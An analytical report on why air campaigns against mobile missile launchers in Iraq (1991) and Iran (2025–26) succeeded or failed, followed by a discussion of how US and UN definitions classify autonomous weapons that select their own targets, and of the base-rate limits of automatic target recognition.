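Aircrews in 1991 reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers. Special forces on the ground claimed another nine to eleven, or about twenty according to the summary volume quoted on Frontline's *weapons* page. Together they claimed roughly 100 launchers, out of a force of perhaps 35. A-10 pilots alone claimed 51, although some of those may have been launchers for short-range rockets.

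The survey's analysts could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, though they allowed that aircraft might have destroyed a few. Iraq had 19 launchers left after the war, so if it started with 35 and hid none, it lost at most 16.

The crews had mostly been hitting decoys, tanker lorries and other objects that looked like launchers on infrared or radar. UN inspectors later found that, even on the ground, they could not tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards. On 30 January 1991 American officers showed journalists a film from an F-15E and said that it had caught at least three mobile launchers, and possibly seven. The vehicles were probably commercial fuel trucks.

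NATO made a similar mistake in Kosovo in 1999. It announced that it had destroyed about a third of Serbia's armoured vehicles, but its own inspectors later found fewer than twenty wrecked tanks. Crews in both wars were judging from a distance and under pressure, and they had every reason to hope they had hit the right vehicle. Inflated counts can then keep commanders from noticing that crews are hitting the wrong targets. In 1991 early claims of destroyed launchers and the drop in launches seemed to support each other, so commanders took weeks to see how badly the hunt was going.

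### Why Iraq fired less anyway

Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds during the war, 33 in the first seven days (an average of 4.7 a day) and 55 in the remaining 36 days (1.5 a day). If the aircraft destroyed few or no launchers, the decline needs another explanation.

A shortage of launchers does not explain the fall in Iraq's rate of fire. Iraq never fired more than 14 missiles in a day, counting by local time, and 19 launchers are known to have survived the war. The pattern over time doesn't fit steady losses either. Firing was lowest in the third and fourth weeks and then partly recovered. Iraq fired about as many missiles in the last eight days as in the second week, which would have been difficult if it had lost most of its launchers.

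According to the survey, the hunt plausibly harassed the crews into firing less. A crew that expects an aircraft overhead has to wait for darkness or low cloud, and may not dare to move at all on a clear night. Aircraft also scattered mines on the routes between missile stores and firing areas, and secretaryrofdefenserock attributes much of the slowdown to this kind of disruption. The hunt therefore had some effect without completing the kill chain, but the threat remained serious. On 25 February, three days before the ceasefire, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers.

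In 1991, Iraq fired about 35% fewer missiles per week than in its 1988 campaign against Iranian cities, when it faced no comparable air attack. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the whole effort reduced missile fire, although the two wars differed in many other ways.

### Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day air offensive against Iran's nuclear programme, commanders, air defences and missiles. Its aircraft quickly won control of the air over western Iran and Tehran, so slow armed drones could circle there for hours. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) describes these drones as a constant presence over the relevant parts of the country. They found and struck many launchers, some shortly before the crews were due to fire. On 22 June an Israeli aircraft caught soldiers loading launchers.

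The F-15E crews hunting launchers over Iraq in 1991 mostly arrived after a launch and tried to find a vehicle that was already leaving. A drone that has been watching a valley since morning can see the launcher come out, and its operators do not have to pick it out from other dark shapes on their first look. Launchers in 1991 usually escaped at the fix step, which the drones' endurance made much easier.

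*The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, cites Israeli media reports that Iran lost 150 to 200 launchers. The institute judged that armed drones, not crewed aircraft, filmed the published strike videos, and that most of the launchers shown still carried missiles. It estimated that Iran lost 100 to 150 missiles this way before it could fire them. Iranian fire fell from 120 missiles on the second day to 22 on the last, and salvos shrank from 40 or more missiles to five or fewer.

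The launcher total rests on Israeli claims, and the army chose which videos of successful strikes to publish, so the videos cannot show how many launchers the drones missed. The drones did carry out many strikes, though. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) credits them with more than 500 strikes and interdictions inside Iran, against all kinds of targets. An executive of Elbit Systems, the drones' maker, said that its Hermes 900 drones had also helped locate dozens of concealed launchers, as Iran International's *Drones helped locate Iran missile launchers during June war, Israeli firm says* (2025) reports.

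Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the Oslo Nuclear Project, wrote for CEPA (2026) that this was arguably the first air campaign to hit an enemy's mobile launchers successfully at scale. That seems right even if the true number was well below Israel's figure.

### Iran from February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 7 April. Hoffmann thinks the launcher hunt depended largely on what the two countries knew before the war, above all where the storage bases were and which routes the launchers would use to leave them.

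Iranian crews did much of their preparation underground. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* describes a checklist that takes as little as an hour, in which the crew load the missile and enter weather, navigation and target data. Outside, a crew could set up and fire in about ten minutes at a prepared site, but an unprepared roadside could add as much as half an hour. After a launch, satellites passed its position to drones, fighters or missile batteries in the Gulf. Drones often found the launchers before they fired. "They are being caught as they are emerging from the tunnels," said Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

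The attackers also tried to control where the launchers could go. They collapsed some tunnel entrances and apparently left others open, so that the crews had to come out where drones were waiting. They bombed the bulldozers Iran sent to clear the blocked entrances. The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was short of bombs that could reach deep enough to destroy the tunnels themselves. The Pentagon kept some of these bombs for possible wars with North Korea and China, and mostly sealed entrances instead.

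Someone also mined the roads, apparently with American anti-tank mines of a type that aircraft scatter. An Iranian news agency published pictures of the mines in March. The investigative group Bellingcat located some of them about two kilometres from the entrance to a reported missile base near Shiraz, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* (2026). Such mines can disable a launcher, close its road, or keep it in an area where a drone can find it more easily.

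Iran also adapted by spreading its launchers around the countryside and hiding them in barns, in thickets and under bridges. It disguised some as ordinary lorries, and Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* (2026) describes an American video of drones or aircraft following and hitting several of these. Such videos do not show the disguises that worked. Two people familiar with American intelligence said that Iranian crews had some success in firing and then moving off before anyone could track them (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*).

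### How much of the striking drones did

Drones may strike a launcher themselves or guide another weapon to it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) examined more than 35 videos released by the American command. Most of the footage seemed to come from long-endurance drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper. A typical clip shows a drone tracking a target and often marking it with a laser before a guided weapon arrives. The MQ-9 can carry that weapon itself or mark the target for a bomb from another aircraft. The study is mainly about air defences, but the method is the same for missile launchers.

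Major G., an Israeli drone operator, gave JNS (2026) a similar account, saying that "the significant part is to find targets" and that launchers are among the main things the squadron looks for. The squadron attacks with a drone if that is the right tool for the strike, and otherwise calls in a fighter. The Israeli defence ministry has credited drones with half of the military's strike operations, but that figure combines the June 2025 campaign with the war in Gaza. Neither government appears to have published how many launchers the drones hit with their own weapons.

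The United States lost up to 11 of the drones in the first weeks, one of them to a missile that hit its hangar in Jordan. Ynet's *Iran downs Israeli drones as fighter jets maneuver to evade air defenses* reports that Iran placed anti-aircraft missiles near its launch sites and shot down several Israeli drones there. Drones can hunt launchers this way only while air defences are weak enough for a slow aircraft to survive for hours.

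None of these accounts describes a weapon that chose a launcher and struck it by itself. Major G. says that the drones can fly autonomously, for instance on the long journey to Iran, and that people step in when precision matters. The autonomy described here applies to flying, not to the decision to attack. The armed forces may have used more autonomy than they have disclosed, but public accounts of the most successful launcher hunts so far describe human operators watching screens.

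The road mines come closest to an exception, since they go off without anyone deciding to attack the vehicle that triggers them. But they do not search for launchers, and a fuel lorry can trigger them too.

### Did the hunt stop the missiles?

Iranian fire dropped very fast. The United Arab Emirates reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three days, according to Hoffmann's newsletter, *Race to the Bottom* (missilematters, 2026). Hoffmann attributed the drop mostly to the loss of launchers. The Pentagon later said missile attacks had fallen by 90%.

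There are other explanations for the drop. Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026) suggests that Iran could no longer coordinate large salvos after the attacks on its leadership, and that firing fewer missiles made them last longer. The Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran* (2026) found little or no evidence that Iran was saving missiles. It argued that doing so would be a poor gamble for a country that was losing the means to fire them, and that Iran's commanders had told units to fire at will. That argument weakens if Iran was keeping its launchers underground to protect them, as American intelligence later suggested. Someone counting launches from outside could not tell a launcher kept in its tunnel from one that had been destroyed.

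Iran also kept firing missiles. On 26 March, almost four weeks into the war, it launched 15 ballistic missiles at the Emirates, according to Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*.

### How many launchers did Iran lose?

The estimate that drew the most attention was that Iran had kept about 75% of its mobile launchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) attributed this figure to an unnamed American official, though people often describe it as a CIA finding. The article also reported a confidential CIA analysis, which found that Iran retained significant missile forces. Earlier counts had been very different.

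| Reported in 2026 | Who counted | Count | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March | Israeli Air Force | Over 300 launchers destroyed | missilematters |
| 15 March | Senior Israeli officer | 260–290 of 410–440 destroyed or out of action | Institute for the Study of War |
| 27 March | Senior Israeli officer | More than 335 destroyed, 70% of launch capacity | Stewart and colleagues |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact | Britzky and colleagues |
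| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% still operational | Britzky and colleagues |
| 7 May | US official | About 75% of pre-war mobile launchers kept | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 13 May | US intelligence | About 70% of mobile launchers kept | The Irish Times |

Much of the gap between the Israeli and American counts in April came from launchers trapped in blocked tunnels. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026) explains that Israel had stopped counting these launchers, while the United States still included them. If both counts were otherwise right, 25% to 30% of Iran's launchers were underground, undamaged and temporarily unusable.

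Each way of counting suits a different purpose. An officer estimating how many missiles may land tonight can ignore a launcher behind a collapsed entrance, but anyone judging whether the campaign has disarmed Iran has to count it, because Iran can dig out the entrance. By early May, American intelligence believed that Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites and to 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz.

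Digging out the tunnels does not fully explain why the American figure rose from about half in early April to 70 or 75% in May. If the April count already included buried launchers, recovering them should have left it unchanged. Britzky and colleagues say only that the count "may" have included them, and perhaps it included only some. Perhaps Iran repaired damaged vehicles, or analysts reviewed the strike films and decided that some of the launchers counted as destroyed were decoys. The public reports do not show which explanation is right.

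The Israeli figures are not entirely consistent with each other either. The count was over 300 on 4 March but no higher than 290 eleven days later. If 335 launchers were 70% of the total, Iran had started with nearly 480, more than the earlier Israeli estimate of 410 to 440. Some of these numbers may include damaged launchers, or measure launch capacity rather than vehicles. Much of the public argument was also about missiles rather than launchers. The March finding that the United States could confirm the destruction of only a third of the stockpile was about missiles, as was President Trump's claim in May that Iran had 18 or 19% left.

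Applying the American percentages from May to the Israeli estimate of the original force suggests that Iran permanently lost between 100 and 130 launchers. Using the April percentage suggests a little over 200. Both estimates are well below the claims of 300 or more, but far above any confirmed number destroyed by aircraft in 1991.

No later count of launchers seems to have become public, and reports from November 2026 cover missiles instead. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) gives an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500, in which officials had low confidence. The top of that range matches the usual estimate of Iran's ballistic missiles before the war. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* reports another estimate of 1,700 or more remaining ballistic missiles, with production at about 50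 a month. The American estimate still spanned a thousand missiles after months of surveillance, so a launcher count given to within a few per cent deserves some suspicion too.

### Faster decisions or better finding?

Faster decisions to fire would have changed almost nothing in 1991. Patrolling crews saw 42 launches, but they failed to find the launcher in 34 cases and used their weapons in the other eight. In those 34 cases, an autonomous weapon with the same sensors would either have found no target or have attacked something other than the launcher.

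Iran is harder to judge, because nobody has published how many launchers escaped while a drone crew had them in view. The reports suggest that the time people took to decide was seldom the main obstacle. Analysts described strikes on emerging launchers as almost instantaneous, with people in control. Most of the launchers that survived seem to have done so underground, where an autonomous weapon is no more useful than one that waits for an order. Secretaryrofdefenserock adds that Iran is vast and mountainous, and the United States had far too few Reapers to watch even a small part of it.

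The time people take to decide on a strike would matter most when a launcher is exposed only briefly. Suppose a launcher stands in the open for ten minutes before it fires, a drone overhead is equally likely to spot it at any moment in that time, and the drone's weapon takes one minute to arrive. If people need three minutes to decide, as in South Korea's Kill Chain plan, the drone has to spot the launcher within the first six minutes, which gives a 60% chance of stopping the missile. With no human decision, the drone has nine minutes, and the chance is 90%. If the launcher stands in the open for 40 minutes, the chances are 90% with a human decision and 97.5% without one.

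Those chances apply only to launchers that a drone spots. The table assumes that every weapon hits and that nobody mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

| Time in the open | Launchers spotted, out of 100 | Stopped with a three-minute decision | Stopped with no decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| 40 minutes | 20 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 40 minutes | 40 | 36 | 39 |

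With short stops, removing the human decision lets the attacker stop 50% more launchers. Spotting 30 launchers instead of 20 would achieve the same with people still deciding. With long stops, spotting just two more would match the gain from removing the decision. An attacker that already spots more than two-thirds of the launchers cannot raise its results by half through better finding, so if stops are also short, it would gain more by removing the human decision. The Iraq hunt was nowhere near that point. The drones over Iran may have approached it at a few closely watched tunnel mouths, but probably not across the country.

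Autonomy can also help find launchers while people still decide whether to strike. Major G. told JNS that letting the drones fly themselves on long flights frees operators to run more aircraft and missions, and every extra drone can watch another tunnel.

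## Weapons that choose their own targets

The drones over Iran were not autonomous weapons by the usual definitions, because people chose their targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on how advanced the technology is. A crude missile can therefore count as autonomous even when a sophisticated drone does not.

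### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A supervised weapon attacks unless somebody stops it, without waiting for approval. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how an operator can switch on the gun's algorithm when too many missiles are coming in at once. Supervision requires a working link and enough time to react, so nobody can supervise a drone that has lost radio contact over North Korea.

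A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that found a launcher in a forest, followed it, identified it, pointed it out to the operator and steered itself into it would still be semi-autonomous if the operator had selected that launcher. Many writers say that a human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised autonomous weapon and "out of the loop" with an unsupervised one.

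Whether a weapon that attacks launchers is autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. The Department of Defense includes a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An operator who picks out three launchers parked outside a tunnel has therefore selected a specific group. If the operator instead tells a drone to attack any Hwasong-18 launcher, they have only named a model, so a drone that then finds and strikes one is an autonomous weapon.

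Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised the 2012 directive. The change matters little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, because a White House memorandum ordered a review within 90 days (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Just Security, July 2026). No newer version seems to be public.

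Autonomous weapons are defined by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend them to do, so one drone may seem to fit both definitions. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends partly on people choosing to let the weapon act alone. If so, a change of orders could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous. The Pentagon generally puts weapons with both modes through the approval procedure for autonomous weapons.

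Gubrud (2015), a critic of American policy, welcomed the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon because it avoids arguments about free will. But Gubrud objected that semi-autonomous weapons, including ones meant to kill people, do not need the special approval. The directive also excludes mines, so the mines that closed roads to Iranian launchers belong to none of these categories. However, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers mundane systems that have existed for decades.

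### Who selects the target?

Suppose a commander approves a target profile and a search of one valley between five and seven in the morning. The profile describes a launcher by features that a drone's sensors can measure, such as its length, its number of axles and the shape of the missile on its back. The drone finds three long vehicles in the valley, rules out a crane and a timber lorry, and strikes the third, which matches the profile. Who selected the launcher, the commander who described it or the drone that picked it out?

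The drone chose its own target under the US Department of Defense's definition of target selection, which is identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The commander approved a type of vehicle, which is not a specific group, and did not know that this particular vehicle was there.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law, draws on how military staffs work to describe selection as a process in which people gradually narrow a large pool of candidates. In NATO, governments first decide which sets of targets a force may consider. Staff then check and rank the candidates, and the crew confirm the target just before the attack.

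In principle, a machine could take over any of these tasks. A weapon that performed all of them would need something close to the computing power and data of an intelligence headquarters, and would have to judge whether its sources were reliable. Sari thinks this is unrealistic for now. A missile that only homes in on a target people have already chosen performs none of the tasks. The drone in the valley falls between these two cases. People chose the category, wrote the profile, decided how close a match had to be and drew the search area, and the drone found an individual vehicle and matched it to the profile. Sari therefore wants governments to argue less about the word "select" and more about which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine.

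The commander cannot complete in advance what Sari calls individuation, confirming that the particular object about to be hit is a target. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's Lieber Institute summary of the paper, illustrates this with an ice-cream van. Agreeing that mobile rocket launchers are military targets does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or the van.

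Governments at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have disagreed about what "select" covers. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, used the word broadly in 2015, to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Britain used it more narrowly in 2018, arguing that systems such as the Phalanx detect targets from parameters a controller has specified, but do not both detect and select them by their own reasoning. By that standard, the drone in the valley might not have selected anything either, since it only applied the commander's description.

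The negotiators' draft of May 2025 referred to weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and their draft of December 2025 restored "identify" before those words. Supporters of the longer wording thought it matched military practice better and would help keep existing weapons out of the definition. Others feared it would create a loophole, because a government could claim that its own staff had identified the target when they wrote the profile, so the weapon had not done all three things by itself.

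The draft of June 2026 closes most of that loophole. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people have set the characteristics of its possible targets, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Under this wording too, the drone selected the launcher. Sari would keep that rule but drop "identify" again, because delegates use the word in at least five ways. Identifying a launcher could mean noticing that something is parked under the trees, recognising the vehicle that a satellite photographed at dawn, matching a vehicle to a profile, writing the profile months earlier, or establishing that the vehicle is a lawful target.

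If the launcher drove away and a different one took its place, a missile that an operator had aimed at the first launcher should not attack the second, but the drone in the valley would. If an officer ordered soldiers to fire at any launcher they saw, most people would say that the soldiers chose which launcher to hit, and it seems reasonable to say the same of the drone. The British reading has some merit, though, when the profile is so specific and the search area so small that only one vehicle could match.

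How often that is true depends on the size of the area and the length of the search. Suppose that vehicles matching the profile, apart from the one the commander has in mind, enter the valley at random, once every ten hours on average. Some of them may be lorries that the software mistakes for launchers. The chance that at least one arrives during a search of t hours is:

chance = 1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance is less than 1% for a five-minute search, 18% for two hours and 63% for ten. In an area four times as large with four times the traffic, the chance for a two-hour search would be 55%. A commander who approves the same profile for a larger area or a longer time therefore leaves more of the choice to the drone.

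### The same launcher in five attacks

In each of the following attacks, a weapon destroys the same North Korean launcher. The attacks differ mainly in what the human knew and decided beforehand.

| Attack | What the human knew | What the human decided | American category | Target of opportunity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An operator fires a missile at a launcher on the screen | Where this launcher was at that moment | To destroy this launcher | Semi-autonomous | Yes, unless the attack was in the plan |
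| An operator fires a missile at the launcher's last known position, and the missile finds it again | Where this launcher had been a few minutes earlier | To destroy this launcher, relying on the missile to find it | Semi-autonomous, if the missile is likely to see only that launcher | Yes, unless the attack was in the plan |
| A commander sends a drone to an area where a launcher is known to be | That a launcher was in the area, but not exactly where | To have it destroyed, using a set profile, area and time | Arguable, but usually autonomous | Only if the report came too late for the plan |
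| A drone patrols an area where a launcher may appear | That launchers might use the area | To have any launcher that appears there destroyed | Autonomous | Not if planners had worked out the attack in advance |
| A drone on another task meets the launcher | Nothing about this launcher | At most, that drones may attack launchers they come across | Autonomous, if it strikes without asking | Yes |

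An operator who fires at a launcher on the screen has selected it. If the operator guides the missile all the way, for instance by holding a laser on the launcher, the American directive does not apply. Some weapons can also lose contact with the operator and still attack the target the operator chose. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, according to Just Security, operators picked the targets on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing the radio signal. Jamming is therefore a reason to use an autonomous weapon only if the jamming starts before anyone has chosen the target.

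A missile fired at a launcher's last known position has to find the launcher with its own seeker. The Department of Defense still calls the missile semi-autonomous if the operators' tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on, even if nobody is watching by then. ChinaTalk gives the example of a pilot who fires a missile at an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, even if the radar is on the roof of a school.

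With a launcher, the result depends on what its crew do in the meantime. If they are still setting up, the seeker can examine a small patch of ground and will probably find the right vehicle. If they drove off at 30 miles an hour five minutes ago, the launcher may be anywhere in about 20 square miles. A missile that searches that whole area and attacks any launcher it finds is no longer limited to the one the operator chose. Sari likewise argues that homing missiles in general start to select their own targets once their users allow the seeker to pick any member of a class within a search area.

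Just Security describes a similar problem with tanks. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The article says it is uncertain whether the drones may search for the individual tanks. Under the directive, drones that attack any tank of the right model in the area are acting as autonomous weapons, because they are no longer attacking a specific group. But if the drones have some way of recognising the tanks from the original formation, the directive gives no figure for how certain the identification must be.

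The attack on a launcher known to be in an area is the hardest to classify. A military lawyer could argue that the commander selected an individual target, "the launcher in that valley", and that the profile only helps the drone find it. This argument holds as long as only one vehicle can match the profile. In the two-hour search described earlier, there was nearly a one-in-five chance of a second match, in which case the drone could not tell which vehicle the commander meant. It seems better to call the drone autonomous unless it can recognise that particular launcher, or the search is so short and the valley so empty that a mix-up is very unlikely.

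The patrolling drone is clearly autonomous, because the commander has approved a rule for attacking launchers without knowing whether one will come. But if planners stationed the drone there to wait for launchers, the launcher is an on-call target, not a target of opportunity. Conversely, an operator who spots a launcher by chance and fires at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon against a target of opportunity. So an unexpected target does not by itself require an autonomous weapon.

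Suppose a drone on its way to attack a radar passes the launcher. If nobody has given it a launcher profile, it should fly on or report what it has seen. If it has a profile and permission to attack, someone or something must still decide whether the launcher is worth more than the radar. Staff in the air operations centre would normally make that judgement.

Users can settle some of these priorities in advance. According to the Lieber Institute, users of the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb set a policy on attacking secondary targets, and the bomb's software learns the features of target types before a strike. A policy could rank launchers above radars. But if the reinforcements that the launcher threatened had already moved to another port, the drone would not have that information unless someone sent it.

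### Weapons built to search

Engineers have been building weapons that search for their own targets since at least the 1980s. Three of these weapons show how much the profile, the search area and the time can vary.

| | Harpy | LOCAAS | Anti-ship Tomahawk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended targets | Air-defence radars | Mobile missile launchers, air-defence vehicles and armoured vehicles | Soviet warships |
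| Target profile | Radar signals that match a stored library | Three-dimensional shapes, measured by laser | Radar echoes and signals from ships |
| Search area | A zone that operators set before launch | A zone of some tens of square miles | The sea around a ship's reported position |
| Duration | About two and a half hours in the original version | About half an hour | The last part of a flight of half an hour or so |
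| Human role | Choose the library and the zone, then launch | Choose the target types and the zone, then launch | Choose the position and search pattern, then launch |
| Outcome | In service since the 1990s | Cancelled before entering service | Withdrawn in the 1990s |

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the closest working example of the patrolling drone. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It circles over the zone, compares the signals it receives with those in its library, and dives on a match without anyone confirming the target. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Sari counts this as genuine target selection, and according to Just Security, the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

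Radars suit this method because they have to transmit to work, whereas a launcher can fire without transmitting. A military radar's signal can also reveal its type. The Harpy's profile covers only the radar, so a match does not show whether the radar is on top of a school.

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which Lockheed Martin developed for the US Air Force in the 1990s and early 2000s, was designed to find vehicles that do not transmit. It was a small, winged, jet-powered munition. After an aircraft released it, it would scan the ground with a laser, build a three-dimensional picture and compare it with stored shapes. Mobile missile launchers were among its main intended targets, so it is the closest precedent for the weapon this report considers. The Air Force never used it in combat, so there is no combat record of how often it would have struck the wrong vehicle. Shape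 also identifies a target less reliably than a radar signal does, because a lorry may have the same shape as a launcher, and a launcher can be hidden under a net.

LOCAAS differed from another group of American weapons that also divided targets among themselves. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that release several smaller guided munitions over a concentration of targets. Each smaller munition then picks a target within the group. The whole weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if people chose the specific group, such as a particular column of tanks. LOCAAS could search a zone even if no one had seen a particular vehicle there.

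The US Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk, which was never fired in combat, was a cruise missile with a range of more than 200 nautical miles. It took about half an hour to fly that far, and in that time a ship travelling at 30 knots could have moved anywhere within an area of about 700 square nautical miles. The missile flew to the ship's reported position and searched the sea around it, where there might also be a merchant ship. The crew had a particular ship in mind, as an operator does when firing at a launcher's last known position, but because the flight took so long, the missile might have to choose among whatever ships it found.

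### Reports of use and a trial

Claims that autonomous weapons have already chosen targets in combat come from very different kinds of sources. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating opponents in March 2020. The panel said the weapon had a "fire, forget and find" capability. STM, the manufacturer, disputes that the weapon acted autonomously and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. Sari adds that the panel's account does not establish that the whole selection process took place on board the weapon.

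Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has called it an autonomous loitering munition, and according to Just Security, it can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator. These claims about what the weapon can do come partly from Russia's enemy, and they do not establish that a V2U chose the target in any particular strike.

The report about Ukraine's own drones is more specific but has less official support. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, published on 10 June 2026, about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without any human taking part in the final decision. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed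 the claim and officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement.

A developer may have inside knowledge of such a test, but also has a commercial interest in making its drones seem advanced. Small Wars Journal suggests that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, although the Libyan report came out five years earlier. The account does not give the target profile, the size of the search area or the number of mistaken attacks. Even if accurate, it is weak evidence about launchers, which are rare and may stand among many similar lorries.

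The Swedish strike took place in a trial, not in combat. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it successfully, using a map that a human had drawn. If the map marked only the edges of a zone, the drone chose its target within a search area set by people, much as a Harpy does. If the map also marked possible targets, the drone had a much narrower choice.

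## How reliably a machine can recognise a launcher

A drone that searches a valley for launchers depends on automatic target recognition, software that classifies objects in sensor data as targets or non-targets. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), a paper on Lockheed Martin software for analysing very large images, traces the field to efforts to detect enemy aircraft on radar in the Second World War. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar methods, divides the task into detection, which finds places in an image where a target may be, and classification, which decides what each object is. In the case of the long vehicle under the trees, the software must first detect that something is there and then classify it as a launcher, a crane or a timber lorry. A launcher escapes if the software fails to detect it, and the drone may destroy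 a crane if the software classifies it wrongly.

### What the sensors record

An optical camera records reflected light, so its pictures show colour, outline and shadow, and people can check them easily. An infrared camera records the heat that objects radiate. It works at night, and an engine that has run recently stands out, but so does a lorry bonnet warmed by the sun.

Radar records the echoes of its own pulses, and metal edges and corners return strong echoes. A vehicle therefore appears as a cluster of bright points with a shadow behind it, and this pattern changes considerably when the radar points down at the vehicle from a different angle.

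Some experimental systems combine several sensors. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, added two cameras to an infrared one. One splits light into 25 narrow bands, and the other measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate after bouncing off a surface. Both respond to a surface's material as well as its appearance, which can help distinguish a metal vehicle from a plastic copy.

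### From examples to a score

Engineers train a classifier on pictures that people have labelled. The classifier gives each picture a score for every possible label, and a training program adjusts its internal numbers slightly to bring the scores closer to the right answer. After many rounds, the engineers test the classifier on pictures they left out of the training. Nobody has to write a rule about axles or missile tubes, but the classifier may come to rely on anything that happened to separate the labels in the training pictures, including the ground around the vehicle.

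The classifier might give the vehicle under the trees a launcher score of 0.93, but that doesn't necessarily mean there is a 93% chance that it is a launcher. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a vehicle. With a lower threshold, the system flags more launchers but also more lorries. Engineers describe the result with two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real launchers that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it flags.

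An autonomous weapon can go directly from flagging an object as a launcher to striking it. Whoever sets the threshold for flagging therefore decides, before the drone takes off, how many lorries it is acceptable to risk hitting for each launcher.

### Fifty launchers among 20,000 vehicles

A system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags, because launchers are rare. In an invented example, a country has 20,000 heavy vehicles, of which 50 are launchers and the rest are lorries, cranes and buses. The system detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,950 vehicles. It therefore flags 45 launchers and about 200 other vehicles, so only about 18% of its flags are right.

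The same result follows from a short formula:

right flags ÷ wrong flags = (launchers ÷ other vehicles) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In this example, the system is 90 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle, but there are 399 other vehicles for every launcher. Wrong flags therefore outnumber right ones by more than four to one. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the number of wrong flags, but the system would also miss more launchers.

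| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 49 | 998 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 45 | 200 | 18% |
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 30 | 10 | 75% |

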